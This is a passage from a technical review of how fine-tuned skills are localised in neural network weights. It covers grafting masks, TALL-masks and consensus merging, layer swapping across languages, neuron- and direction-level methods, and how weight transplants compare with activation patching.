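| QQP (are these questions duplicates?) | 79.6 | 76.3 | 57.0 | 51.6 | 0.88 |

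All the masks in the table cover 0.01% of the weights. The "sensitive" weights are those with the highest Fisher information in the base model, roughly the ones its predictions depend on most. Masks of these weights do well on SST-2 but much worse on the other tasks. The learned masks clearly beat masks of the weights that moved most, especially when the masks are small, although many of those weights remain in the final region.

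A region this small can't contain a whole sentiment classifier. When Panigrahi and colleagues set the weights outside the mask to zero instead of to their base values, the model failed even when the mask kept 90% of the weights. The region works only in combination with what the base model already does, and it may hold little more than an adjustment. The region's weights were mostly in the middle layers, concentrated in the attention heads' value matrices (which determine what information a head passes on), the first half of each MLP layer, and the LayerNorm parameters (which rescale the vectors in the residual stream).

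Grafting also does not transfer all of the fine-tuned model's behaviour. Fine-tuned models were overconfident, and grafting cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 7.5 to 2.5 points on single-sentence tasks. A model fine-tuned on QNLI scored 62.1% on SNLI, a related task with a different kind of sentence pair, while its graft scored 80.1%. Panigrahi and colleagues suggest that the region captures a purer form of the skill, without the quirks of one dataset. That seems plausible, but these differences also mean that the region is sufficient to reproduce the fine-tuned model's accuracy but not its behaviour in general.

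BitFit trains only a network's biases (the constants added to each neuron's weighted sum). It matches full fine-tuning on SST-2 and nearly matches it on QNLI. But transplanting the biases from an ordinary fine-tuned model into the base model works poorly. So even if a set of weights can learn a task when trained alone, ordinary fine-tuning may not store the task in those weights.

The findings extend somewhat beyond this setting. With 50,000 examples per class, regions containing 0.03% of the weights were enough to keep over 95% of the accuracy. GPT-2 small needed 0.05%, and its grafts lost 1.2 points on single-sentence tasks and 3.4 on two-sentence tasks.

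### Several tasks in one network

Regions found in separately fine-tuned models provide little evidence about whether a single network uses different regions for different tasks. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore fine-tuned one RoBERTa model on eight datasets at once and learned a separate mask for each dataset.

The regions overlapped little, though similar tasks shared more weights. Grafting one region into the base model mostly helped with that region's own task and closely related ones. The region for MRPC, which asks whether two sentences are paraphrases, helped with QQP, but QQP's region did not help with MRPC. QNLI's region also helped with QQP, perhaps because both tasks involve questions.

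The team then grafted the union of several regions, which kept around 70% of the accuracy gain on the chosen tasks and related ones, without a similar gain on the others. Nobody had trained the regions to work together, so this is fairly good evidence that they are specific to their tasks. Ten further gradient steps on the combined mask raised the 70% to about 80%.

It is incomplete evidence, though, because the team did not also reset the regions in the multi-task model. The amount of overlap also depends on where the search starts. These masks started empty. When the team instead started every search from the same weights, the ones that had changed most, the regions overlapped more because they shared a starting point.

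A further experiment trained one model on QNLI, AG News and SST-2 in turn. Ordinary training on the later tasks reduced QNLI accuracy from 88.0% to 67.5%. When training on each task could change only that task's region, excluding any weights already assigned to earlier tasks, QNLI accuracy stayed at 86.5%. But the method resets the later tasks' weights before testing QNLI, so training on those tasks could not have reduced this score. The result for SST-2, the last task, is more informative because the model scored 92.5% with the other two regions still in place.

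### The optimiser changes the answer

All the single-task results so far come from models fine-tuned with SGD, but most language-model training uses AdamW or a similar optimiser. When Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on SST-2 and QNLI with AdamW, they could not find a sparse region that worked well for grafting, even though AdamW and SGD produce similar accuracy.

This is likely because AdamW divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. Weights with tiny gradients then move almost as far as weights with large ones, which may spread the useful change across many more weights. Panigrahi and colleagues don't test this explanation, but their remedy is consistent with it. Sparse regions reappeared when they added an L1 penalty to fine-tuning (0.001 times the sum of the absolute weight changes), which discourages small changes that bring little benefit.

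This weakens the idea that a skill has a natural location in a network. With the same base model, task and data, whether a small region was enough to transfer the skill depended only on the training procedure. Someone who wants localised skills could train for them, but a model that someone else trained with AdamW may not have any.

AdamW did produce task-specific regions in the multi-task model, even without an L1 penalty. Panigrahi and colleagues speculate that learning many tasks together encourages a network to separate them. But the comparison may be confounded, because the multi-task searches started from an empty mask, while the standard single-task search starts from the weights that changed most during fine-tuning. Those weights may be a poor starting point after AdamW. Repeating the single-task search from an empty mask would help show whether those models really lack sparse regions.

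### Localising first and merging second

He, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Localize-and-Stitch*, turn grafting into a merging method. It is close to what Khan and colleagues had in mind, since it explicitly locates each task before combining the experts. For each expert, the method chooses scores that minimise

L(θ₀ + σ(s) ⊙ τ) + λ Σ σ(sⱼ)

The second term adds a penalty of λ for every weight in the mask, so a weight is worth including only if it reduces the loss enough to offset that penalty. After training, He and colleagues round each σ(s) to 0 or 1. To merge, they add all the masked task vectors to the base model, averaging the changes where masks overlap.

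Masks covering 1% of the weights, a hundred times as many as in Panigrahi's regions, recovered an average of 99.1% of the fine-tuned score across twelve RoBERTa tasks and 98.9% across eight CLIP image tasks. The figure for GPT2-XL was 95.3%, but this includes MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four options per question. The fine-tuned model scored 27.3% on MMLU and the graft 26.4%, both so close to the 25% expected from guessing that the recovery means very little.

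The merged RoBERTa model averaged 75.9, compared with 67.5 for task arithmetic, 62.1 for TIES and 81.1 for the separate experts. A region that was sufficient on its own did not always work as well after merging. On TREC, a question classification task, the graft scored 91.8% but the merged model only 78.2%. TREC's mask overlapped only slightly with each of the other eleven, but these overlaps could total up to 70% of its weights. The loss could therefore come from averaging shared weights or from the effects of other tasks' weights.

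He and colleagues also offer a version that needs no data, which keeps the 5% of weights that changed most in each expert and merges them in the same way. It averaged 73.4, still well above task arithmetic, so a merge can evidently do well with a much cruder way of locating the tasks. Merging regions found with Panigrahi's method scored slightly higher than merging the team's own (76.3 against 75.9), although Panigrahi's individual grafts were slightly worse (80.1 against 80.4). These differences are tiny, but they don't support treating merging performance as a precise measure of localisation.

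He et al. call the regions "compact and interpretable representations" of the tasks, mainly because of how they overlap. They measured overlap by Jaccard similarity, the number of weights in both masks divided by the number in either. Most pairs of tasks scored below 0.05, but SST-2 and MR, two sentiment tasks that use film reviews, scored 0.28. For the four sentiment tasks, the masked task vectors had cosine similarities of 0.89 to 0.96, so fine-tuning had changed the shared weights in nearly the same way. The researchers conclude that the overlap contains a shared skill.

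Two random masks of this size would have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.005, so 0.28 is far above chance. It is less clear what the tasks share. They may use the same answer words, in which case the shared weights could be making the model output "great" or "terrible" rather than helping it judge sentiment, much as the mathematics task vector mostly promoted "Okay". The masks might also overlap because they select the same type of parameter. He and colleagues found the chosen weights concentrated in LayerNorm, and suggest these weights adjust the network to text that differs from its pretraining data. Overlap isn't always a sign of a common skill. In a separate test with QNLI and MNLI, two tasks that interfere with each other, more overlap made the merged model worse.

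### Transplanting whole layers

Transplanting whole layers is much coarser, but it requires no learned mask. In *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024) wanted a model that could solve mathematics problems in languages with little mathematical training data. They fine-tuned one Llama 3.1 8B expert on English mathematics and a second on general instructions in another language.

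The first attempt to shrink the mathematics expert's task vector was to reset the rows of each matrix that had changed least. This reduced performance unless more than 70 to 80% of the parameters were kept. Resetting the first five and last two of the 32 layers did not reduce performance, so those seven layers' changes were unnecessary for mathematics and the changes in the other 25 were sufficient. But 25 of 32 layers is 78%, so choosing by layer did not locate the skill in a smaller part of the network than choosing by row did.

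Earlier research had linked the outer layers to converting other languages into and out of the model's internal representations. Bandarkar and colleagues therefore filled the outer layers with those of the language expert. The table shows average accuracy on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages:

| Language | Base model | Language expert | Mathematics expert | Averaged weights | Layer swap |
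|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 24.8 | 24.7 | 29.5 | 29.3 | 32.4 |
| Telugu | 12.0 | 20.0 | 20.1 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| Bengali | 29.2 | 33.5 | 38.3 | 36.8 | 37.1 |
| Japanese | 33.6 | 35.9 | 42.7 | 38.7 | 38.5 |

With the default choice of layers, the swap beat both experts in Swahili and Telugu but not in Bengali or Japanese. Bandarkar and colleagues suspect that their Japanese experts were weak. Any choice of three to five bottom layers and zero to two top layers worked about equally well, so there is no sharp boundary between "language layers" and "mathematics layers".

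Bandarkar and Peng (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs*, added an important control by resetting the middle layers instead. They trained four models on English mathematics and averaged the English MGSM scores:

| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before mathematics training | 78.4% |
| After training all layers | 80.1% |
| First eight and last four layers reset | 79.8% |
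| Middle layers reset | 78.9% |

The middle layers have a transplant score of 0.82 and a reset score of 0.71. Few experiments test both sufficiency, as the transplant does, and necessity, as the reset does, and the middle layers do reasonably well on both. However, the whole gain from training is only 1.7 points. MGSM has 250 problems per language, so that gain is about four problems per model, and both scores could easily change in another run.

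Bandarkar and Peng also tried training only the layers that the swap would keep. Average accuracy in Swahili, Bengali and Telugu was 20.4%, compared with 21.5% when they trained every layer and discarded some afterwards. Training only the kept layers did worse even though those layers could learn to work without the changes that the swap would remove. Those changes may have helped the other layers to learn, even if the finished model didn't need them.

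In *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026) moved layers between models that had learned the same skill in different languages. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to write out long solutions in English, French, German, Spanish, Chinese or Swahili. Models that reasoned in their own language did slightly worse than models given the same questions but trained to reason in English.

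The team copied blocks of ten layers from the English model into the French one and measured both accuracy and how often the reasoning stayed in French. Copying early blocks kept the reasoning in French but barely improved accuracy, while copying blocks that extended past layer 22 made the model switch to English. Copying layers 13 to 22 raised the French average from 72.4% to 74.7% without causing the switch, which closed 89% of the gap to reasoning in English. The swap closed 83% of the gap in German, 60% in Swahili and all of it in Spanish.

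The benefit to the French model disappeared when the donor was German or Chinese, which rules out the possibility that any foreign middle layers would help. But the French model could already reason, so the experiment locates a small advantage of the English model rather than reasoning as a whole. The location also varied by language. For Chinese, transplanting the same ten layers made about 60% of the solutions revert to English, so the team used layers 13 to 20 instead and closed only 27% of the gap.

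Other layer experiments are harder to interpret. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) swapped blocks of layers in both directions between base and fine-tuned models. In the 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 model, replacing the first or last fifth of the layers lowered MMLU accuracy by 0.001 or 0.002, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.003. These effects are too small to show where a skill is located. The paper's stronger evidence comes from the 7-billion-parameter version, which scored 37.5% on GSM8K when only some middle layers were trained, against 28% when all layers were trained with LoRA. As with BitFit, this shows where training works well but doesn't establish where ordinary fine-tuning puts a skill.

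*Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (2026) selects a small fraction of channels by comparing two models' activations, transfers their weights, and then briefly fine-tunes the resulting model. The fine-tuning makes it hard to tell how much of the ability came from the transplant. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) also tests whether the layers it locates can improve reasoning in another model. These layers vary with the pair of models and even with the input dataset, so they may not be stable. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) extends layer swapping to a safety expert and a multilingual expert, and chooses separately between their attention and MLP blocks.

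### Which of the five tests the transplants pass

Most of these experiments test sufficiency, because building a working model requires nothing more:

| Experiment | Sufficient | Necessary | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panigrahi and colleagues, one task | Yes after SGD, no after AdamW | Not tested | Not tested |
| Panigrahi and colleagues, eight tasks | Largely | Not tested | Mostly, when grafted into the base |
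| He and colleagues | Yes for RoBERTa and CLIP | Not tested | Only indirect evidence, from overlaps |
| Bandarkar and colleagues, middle layers | Yes | Not tested | Partly |
| Bandarkar and Peng, middle layers | Mostly, for a small gain | Mostly, for a small gain | Partly |
| Lasbordes and colleagues, middle layers | For most of the English advantage, except in Chinese | Not tested | Yes, in leaving the reasoning language unchanged |

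Uniqueness and stability mostly require other experiments, although the AdamW result already counts against stability across optimisers.

The missing necessity tests would take little compute. There is some reason to expect a negative result for the learned masks. On SST-2, the sensitive weights recovered 90% of the gain from fine-tuning, but their Jaccard similarity with the learned region was only about 0.09. Resetting the learned region would leave most of those weights at their fine-tuned values, so the model might classify sentiment almost as well as before.

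## Masks computed from a merged model

Grafting finds its masks by gradient descent on labelled examples. *Localizing Task Information for Improved Model Merging and Compression* (Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2024) introduced TALL-masks, which takes much less computation because it makes only one comparison per weight. It starts from the sum of all the experts' task vectors and tries to recover each expert by switching off the changes that expert doesn't need. The masks therefore come from the merge itself, which is close to what Khan and colleagues hoped merging could provide.

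### How the rule works

Let τ_sum = τ₁ + … + τₙ be the sum of the task vectors. For task t, the method looks for the mask m that brings the network θ₀ + m ⊙ τ_sum as close as possible to the expert, θ₀ + τₜ. It measures distance by adding up the absolute differences between corresponding weights, so it can decide about each weight separately. Dropping a weight's change leaves an error of |τₜ|, and keeping it leaves an error of |τ_sum − τₜ|. The best mask therefore keeps a weight when

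|τₜ| ≥ |τ_sum − τₜ|

The right-hand side is the net change made by all the other tasks. Wang and colleagues then add a factor λ:

|τₜ| ≥ λ |τ_sum − τₜ|

A smaller λ keeps more weights. For each task, the team tried values from 0.2 to 0.6 and chose the one with the best accuracy on held-out data.

Each weight in the mask receives the sum of all the tasks' changes, rather than the expert's own value as in a graft. At λ = 0.4, the other tasks' net change to a weight in the mask can be up to 2.5 times as large as the task's own.

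Wang and colleagues classify weights by how many masks include them. A *catastrophic* weight is in no mask, a *selfish* weight is in exactly one, and a *general* weight is in at least two. A general weight that is in every mask is also *universal*. Two weights in a merge of three tasks show how the classes work:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes made by tasks A, B and C | 0.9, 0.1, 0.0 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 |
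| Sum | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Net change by the other tasks, for A, B and C | 0.1, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 |
| Masks that include it at λ = 1 | A only (selfish) | None (catastrophic) |
| Masks that include it at λ = 0.4 | A only (selfish) | All three (universal) |

The first weight is selfish at both settings. The second changes from catastrophic to universal only because the threshold dropped from 0.6 to 0.24. The catastrophic label is also odd, since all three experts made exactly the same change to this weight.

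This gets worse with more tasks. If n experts make the same change to a weight, the rule keeps it only when λ is at most 1/(n − 1). For eight tasks that is about 0.14, which is below the smallest value the team tried. Even at λ = 0.2, if all the experts moved a weight in the same direction, a task's mask includes it only if that task contributed at least a sixth of the total change, so at most six of the eight masks can include it. A universal weight in an eight-task sum must therefore be one that some experts raised and others lowered, or one that no expert changed.

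The classes also depend on the scale of the merge. *Training-free Task Classification for Multi-Task Model Merging* (Son, Jung and Baik, 2026) gives the same rule but first multiplies the sum by α. With α = 1/3, the merged change to weight 2 is 0.3, the same as in every expert, so the weight is universal at any λ.

With two tasks and λ = 1, the rule for task A's mask reduces to |τ_A| ≥ |τ_B|. Each weight goes in the mask of the task that changed it more, regardless of what the weight does, and an exact tie puts it in both masks. A large change that has no effect on task A would therefore outweigh a small change that task B depends on. Doubling all of A's changes could also add many weights to A's mask without adding any new ability.

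Even noise would produce masks that look meaningful. If the weight changes from fine-tuning eight experts were independent draws from the same normal distribution, each mask would keep about 48% of the weights at λ = 0.4, and a large network would contain weights in all four classes.

### What the masks recover

The masks work very well as a way of getting the experts back. On 20 image tasks with the smallest CLIP model tested, the average accuracies were:

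| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 56.1% |
| Task arithmetic, one network for all tasks | 60.6% |
| Summed task vectors with each task's mask | 90.6% |
| Separate experts | 91.3% |

The masked networks kept over 99% of the experts' accuracy here, and at least 98.8% in the other image tests. When Wang and colleagues built the masks from a TIES merge instead of a plain sum, the networks kept at least 99% in every image test. Language results varied more, with the networks keeping between 95% and 102% on three sets of tasks for T5-large. Storing the base model, one summed task vector and 20 masks took 8.2 gigabits, compared with 57 for the separate models.

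So adding the task vectors had not erased what each expert learned. But each mask produces a different network, not one merged model, and Son and colleagues point out that someone has to know an input's task before choosing the mask. Their own method predicts the task by comparing the input's features with a few typical directions for each task, computed from as few as 32 examples.

The recovery is weaker evidence about location. The rule is designed to rebuild the expert's weights, and a network with nearly the same weights should behave like the expert, regardless of which weights affect the task. The team uses behaviour only to choose λ, a single number per task, and to test the result. A mask could therefore include thousands of weights that have no effect on the task, and the accuracy figures would not show this.

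The exact choice of mask may matter little with the largest CLIP model. Wang and colleagues also built cruder masks by keeping the 10% of weights with the largest values. On the 20 image tasks, these masks kept 96.5% of the experts' accuracy with the largest model, where TALL-masks kept 98.9%, but only 82% with the smallest.

### Removing selfish and catastrophic weights

If the classes describe what weights do, removing the catastrophic weights should improve a merge. Removing the selfish weights might also help, because each matters for only one task and may interfere with the others. Consensus Merging, proposed by Wang and colleagues, removes both by keeping only the weights that appear in at least k masks, with k = 2 by default. It produces a single network that needs no masks when in use.

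Removing both the catastrophic and the selfish weights usually helped. With the largest CLIP model and 20 tasks, it raised task arithmetic from 74.0% to 78.9% and TIES from 75.7% to 76.8%. Most of the benefit seems to come from removing the catastrophic weights. In the smallest CLIP model, removing them alone raised task arithmetic from 60.6% to 64.5%, and removing the selfish weights as well added only 0.9 points.

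Removing selfish weights sometimes did harm. Starting from a TIES merge in that model, accuracy rose from 63.3% to 64.5% without the catastrophic weights, but fell back to 63.2% without the selfish ones. The effect was larger for experts trained with (IA)³, a method that learns only a small set of scaling factors:

| Eleven language tasks, (IA)³ experts | Task arithmetic | TIES |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified merge | 59.7% | 56.1% |
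| Catastrophic weights removed | 60.8% | 59.2% |
| Selfish weights removed too | 55.7% | 53.1% |

These results suggest that the rule finds some changes that hurt the merged model. They don't show that a selfish weight serves only one task. Testing that would require removing the weight and measuring each task separately. Part of the gain could also come from having fewer changes, because the comparison is with the unmodified merge rather than with one that drops the same number of weights at random.

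Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *CALM* that weights that work well for one task alone may not stay effective after merging. Their method merges most of the tasks by task arithmetic, then adds each remaining expert through a mask optimised on examples from all the tasks. This is sensible for building a merged model, but it makes the masks harder to interpret, because the same expert could get a different mask when merged with different experts.

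### Giving each task its own random weights

Wang and colleagues also tested whether merges lose accuracy because adding task vectors destroys information or because the tasks interfere with one another. To rule out the first explanation, they randomly divided a CLIP model's weights into eight equal shares and trained each of eight image tasks on its own share. No two experts changed the same weight, so adding their task vectors preserved every change exactly.

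| | Normal fine-tuning | Separate random shares |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of the experts | 92.8% | 89.8% |
| Accuracy after merging by task arithmetic | 71.5% | 68.8% |
| Merged accuracy relative to the experts | 77.0% | 76.6% |

Merging reduced performance by almost exactly as much as before. TIES attributes interference to experts competing over the same weights, but here the interference remained even though the experts did not compete.

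Training tasks on separate weights does not keep them apart, because an input from task A still passes through the whole merged model, including the weights trained only on task B. Changing those weights alters the features that reach A's weights and the final classification. Keeping the tasks apart would require weight disentanglement, which a mask on training does nothing to ensure.

The experiment is just as much a problem for anyone who wants to infer locations from a mask. TALL-masks would recover the eight shares perfectly at any positive λ, since no other expert changed those weights, and every changed weight would count as selfish. Each share would also pass the sufficiency test, because transplanting it into the base model reproduces the expert exactly. A researcher who didn't know how the models had been trained might conclude that the network keeps eight skills in eight distinct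 places, when in fact a random draw chose those places. Restricting each expert to its share lowered scores by only 3 points on average, which suggests that many other draws would have worked about as well.

### Neurons and attention heads as units

A single weight is an awkward unit for interpretation anyway, since it has an effect only together with the other weights of its neuron or head. Newer merging methods use larger units. Fang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *To See a World in a Spark of Neuron*, introduced NeuroMerging, which works on one neuron at a time. If w₀ is the list of a neuron's incoming weights in the base model and τ is how fine-tuning changed them, the method splits τ into a part parallel to w₀ and a part at right angles to it:

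τ_parallel = (τ · w₀ / ‖w₀‖²) w₀

τ_orthogonal = τ − τ_parallel

Suppose w₀ is (2, 0) and the change is (0.4, 0.3). The parallel part, (0.4, 0), makes the neuron 20% more sensitive to the input it already responded to. The orthogonal part, (0, 0.3), makes it respond to an input that previously had no effect on it.

In T5-large, keeping only the orthogonal parts preserved nearly all of the experts' performance, while keeping only the parallel parts caused a large drop. Fang and colleagues conclude that the orthogonal part contains most of what is specific to a task. They may be right, but the comparison is very uneven. A neuron in T5-large's MLP layers has 1,024 incoming weights, so the parallel part covers one dimension and the orthogonal part covers the other 1,023. Even a random change would have only about a thousandth of its squared size in the parallel part, so dropping that part would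 remove almost nothing.

NeuroMerging scored slightly higher than TIES when merging models for seven language tasks, at 82.2% against 79.5% with both methods' settings tuned on validation data. But it doesn't identify which neurons matter, because it splits the changes to every neuron in the same way.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *CASS*, do select particular neurons and heads. They run some of a task's inputs through the expert and measure how much each unit adds to the residual stream. A neuron's score is its average activation, ignoring the sign, multiplied by the length of its output vector. Many heads are active on every task, so a head's score is relative:

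score = (contribution on this task − average over the merged tasks) / average over the merged tasks

The method keeps the expert's changes to the highest-scoring units and resets the rest to the base model. Unlike TALL-masks, this produces a real transplant, since the changes it keeps are the expert's own. Li and colleagues report how well the masked experts perform, which is enough to calculate average transplant scores:

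| Model | Base | Masked expert | Full expert | Transplant score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, 8 tasks | 47.0 | 79.3 | 85.9 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, 4 tasks | 0.720 | 0.910 | 1.000 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 4 tasks | 0.768 | 0.975 | 1.000 | 0.89 |

The average for the smallest Qwen model combines very different results. The masked experts recovered 89% of the gain in coding but only 44% of the gain in safety.

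Filtering with the masks before merging improved nearly every method tested. In one CLIP model, it raised task arithmetic's score on 20 image tasks from 65.0% to 70.0%. Random masks of the same size and structure gave no consistent improvement and made the RoBERTa merge worse, which shows that the choice of units matters, at least for merging.

It is less clear that the scores identify the units that learned the task during fine-tuning. They measure how active a unit is in the expert, not how much fine-tuning changed it or whether the task depends on it. A neuron that was already active on computer code in the base model would score highly for coding even if fine-tuning changed it in a way that had no effect. *Weight Patching* scores components by transplanting their weights, which is a more direct test. In a variant of CASS, Li and colleagues chose units by their activity in the base model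 and fine-tuned only those. The resulting experts reached 95% and 92% of normal performance in the two Qwen models. As with BitFit, this doesn't show which units would learn the task in ordinary fine-tuning.

The relative score also makes a head's role depend on which other tasks are in the merge. Suppose a head contributes 12 units on coding. If the only other task is safety, where it contributes 6, the average is 9 and its coding score is +0.33. If the other task is mathematics, where it contributes 14, the average is 13 and its coding score is −0.08, even though the head and the coding expert are the same.

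In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the most active fifth of neurons overlapped little between tasks. In one middle layer the Jaccard similarity was near zero, whereas two randomly chosen fifths would score about 0.11, so the tasks seem to favour different neurons there. Coding and mathematics shared a moderate number of selective heads, mostly in deeper layers, while heads selective for safety were more common in earlier layers. Li and colleagues avoid calling this strict mechanistic localisation. They used a single random seed, so the pattern might not hold after retraining.

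### Directions with readable labels

Directions in weight matrices are another possible unit. Crisostomi finds them by singular value decomposition, which writes the change in a layer's matrix as a sum:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

If the matrix acts on a column of inputs, each direction has an input pattern v, an output vector u and a strength σ. Crisostomi calls the u's and v's task singular vectors. A few strong directions usually account for most of the change, so TSV-Merge can discard the rest.

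These directions are especially easy to examine in CLIP, because the model represents images and text in the same space. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt used this shared space to label directions in the outputs of attention heads with short descriptions, and found heads that specialise in properties such as counting or location (*Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, 2023). Crisostomi also decoded task singular vectors into text for several datasets.

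In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned CLIP on flowers, pets and birds, then decomposed the change in each attention head's value-output matrix (the product of its value matrix and output weights) into singular vectors. An algorithm expressed each vector as a combination of a few concepts, without using any images. The labels for the strongest vectors included "alpine flowers" and "camelia flower" for the flower model, and "english bulldog" and "egyptian mau" for the pet model. A language model judged most of the vectors relevant to the fine-tuning task. The main singular vectors of the full matrices had barely changed, so the task was visible only in the difference from the base model.

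A relevant label shows what a direction resembles, but not that the network needs it. Liao, Bao and Cao (2026), in *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*, tested this in five CLIP models, including one that learned to recognise 13 patterns in synthetic financial charts. They first transplanted all the value-output changes and, separately, reset them. They then took the transplanted models and removed the directions whose labels matched the task, comparing the damage with that from removing equally many random directions in the same heads. The last column shows how much more of the fine-tuning gain disappeared with the labelled directions:

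| Task | Transplant score of value-output changes | Reset score | Extra loss from removing labelled directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial charts | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| Satellite images | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| Flowers, larger model | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Aircraft | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Flowers, smaller model | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

Removing the labelled directions always had more effect than removing random ones, so the labels aren't meaningless. But the team had set a stricter criterion: removing the labelled directions should undo at least half of what the transplant recovered, and at least twice as much as removing random ones did. Only the satellite model met it. In the larger flower model, 74 of 96 heads had directions with flower-related labels, yet removing those directions undid little of that recovery.

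The value-output changes as a whole were partly or largely sufficient, but hardly necessary. They also beat random selections of the same size, which kept about a sixth of the changes in each layer. On the charts, the value-output changes recovered 75% of the improvement in loss, while the random selections still recovered 56%.

Even the extra damage from removing labelled directions is hard to attribute to fine-tuning, because the removal deletes everything the head writes in those directions, including what it already wrote in the base model. In the chart model, the full matrix was on average 28 times as strong in the chosen directions as the fine-tuning change, so most of what the team removed was already in the base model.

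The labels may also come from the words in the training data. Liao and colleagues trained another model on the same chart images with the same settings, but replaced the financial descriptions it had to match with generic text. Training still succeeded, with the loss falling from 0.53 to 0.04, but the number of heads with finance-related directions fell from 41 to zero. Much of what the labels pick up in the chart model therefore seems to be the text the images had to match, rather than the visual skill of telling charts apart.

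## Weight transplants compared with activation patching

Liao and colleagues tested their labels by changing weights, but interpretability researchers usually change activations instead. The standard method, activation patching, copies a component's output from one run of a network into another to see whether the behaviour carries over. Activation patching and weight transplants have much the same purpose, but they can lead researchers to very different parts of the same model.

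### How activation patching works

Suppose a researcher wants to know which attention heads tell a language model what country a sentence is about. The experiment takes three runs:

1. Run the model on "The capital of France is" and save each head's output. The model predicts "Paris".
2. Run it on "The capital of Italy is". The model now gives "Paris" almost no probability.
3. Repeat the second run, but replace one head's output with the one saved from the first run. The rest of the network carries on from there as usual.

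If F is the probability of "Paris", the head's score is

patching score = [F(patched) − F(Italy)] / [F(France) − F(Italy)]

If the probability is 0.90 for the French sentence, 0.02 for the Italian one and 0.46 for the patched run, the score is 0.5. This score is calculated the same way as the transplant score, but for a patched activation instead of transplanted weights. Researchers can also patch from the Italian run into the French one to test whether the model needs the head's usual output.

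The choice of second sentence limits what the experiment can find. Both sentences here are about a capital, so it can only find heads that carry information about the country. If the second sentence were "The currency of France is", it would find heads that carry information about whether the capital or the currency is wanted. Because the experiment uses only one model, it can show which heads a behaviour depends on but not what fine-tuning changed.

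### Patching between a base model and a fine-tuned model

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) patched activations between two models instead of between two sentences. In their method, cross-model activation patching, both models receive the same input, and the researcher copies a component's output from the fine-tuned model into the base model's run.

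Each prompt described the contents of seven boxes, in the form "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and the model had to output what one of the boxes contained. Llama-7B was right 66% of the time. Goat-7B, a version of Llama-7B fine-tuned on arithmetic, was right 82% of the time, even though its fine-tuning did not involve boxes.

The team first found 72 attention heads that Llama-7B uses to do the task in stages. The earlier stages find the position of the right object in the text and pass it on, and the last stage uses it to retrieve the object's name. When the team replaced every other head's output with its average, accuracy stayed at 66%. The same 72 heads scored 73% in Goat, while random sets of heads scored about zero. A new search in Goat found 175 heads, roughly the original 72 plus others that do the same jobs.

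Prakash and colleagues then patched Goat's outputs into Llama-7B one stage at a time. Patching the fetching heads alone raised Llama's accuracy to Goat's level, and patching the heads that pass on the position also helped a lot. Training on arithmetic therefore seems to have strengthened a mechanism that the base model already had, much as the word "Okay" prompted Olmo to do reasoning it was already capable of.

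However, the fetching heads could have restored the whole gain even if fine-tuning had left their weights unchanged. Their outputs depend on what the earlier heads pass to them, and those heads were also working better.

The problem is worse when the patch covers the residual stream. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) patched a base model's activations at layer 18, using only the directions in which they differed most from a fine-tuned model's. Sixteen directions recovered about 91 to 94% of the fine-tuned model's performance. These directions compactly describe what the first 18 layers deliver, but the changed weights could be in any of those layers, since all of them contribute to the stream.

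### What an activation carries with it

The difference between the two interventions is easy to write down. Let g(w, h) be the output of a component with weights w and input h, with the subscript b for the base model and f for the fine-tuned model. The base model computes g(w_b, h_b). Each intervention replaces that output with another:

activation patching: g(w_f, h_f)

weight transplant: g(w_f, h_b)

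Weight transplants and activation patching both use the component's fine-tuned weights, but activation patching also uses the component's input from the fine-tuned model, h_f, which reflects every change earlier in the network. If nothing earlier has changed, h_f equals h_b, the component's input in the base model, and the two interventions are identical.

A toy network shows how far apart they can be. Ten neurons feed one attention head, which adds up their outputs and passes on the total. Fine-tuning raises each neuron's output from 0 to 0.1 and leaves the head's weights alone, so the network's output rises from 0 to 1:

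| Component | Score under activation patching | Score under weight transplant |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The head | 1 | 0 |

Activation patching can rank a head first even though fine-tuning never changed its weights. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (Nief, Reber and colleagues, 2025) objects that patching an activation overwrites all the information that was flowing into it, so the experiment can't distinguish a component that extracts new information from one that passes along what earlier components computed.

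Weight transplants can also miss a component's contribution, as they did in the product network. Suppose fine-tuning had also made the head double its input. The fine-tuned model would output 2, and half of that would be due to the head. But transplanting the head alone would still score 0, because the head receives only zeros in the base model.

### How weight patching scores a component

Sun, Zhang and colleagues compared the two interventions directly in *Weight Patching* (2026). They used Llama base models with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters and the instruction-tuned version of each, which was trained further to better follow users' requests. Their method, weight patching, copies the weights of one head or neuron from the tuned model into the base model and measures the effect on the same input.

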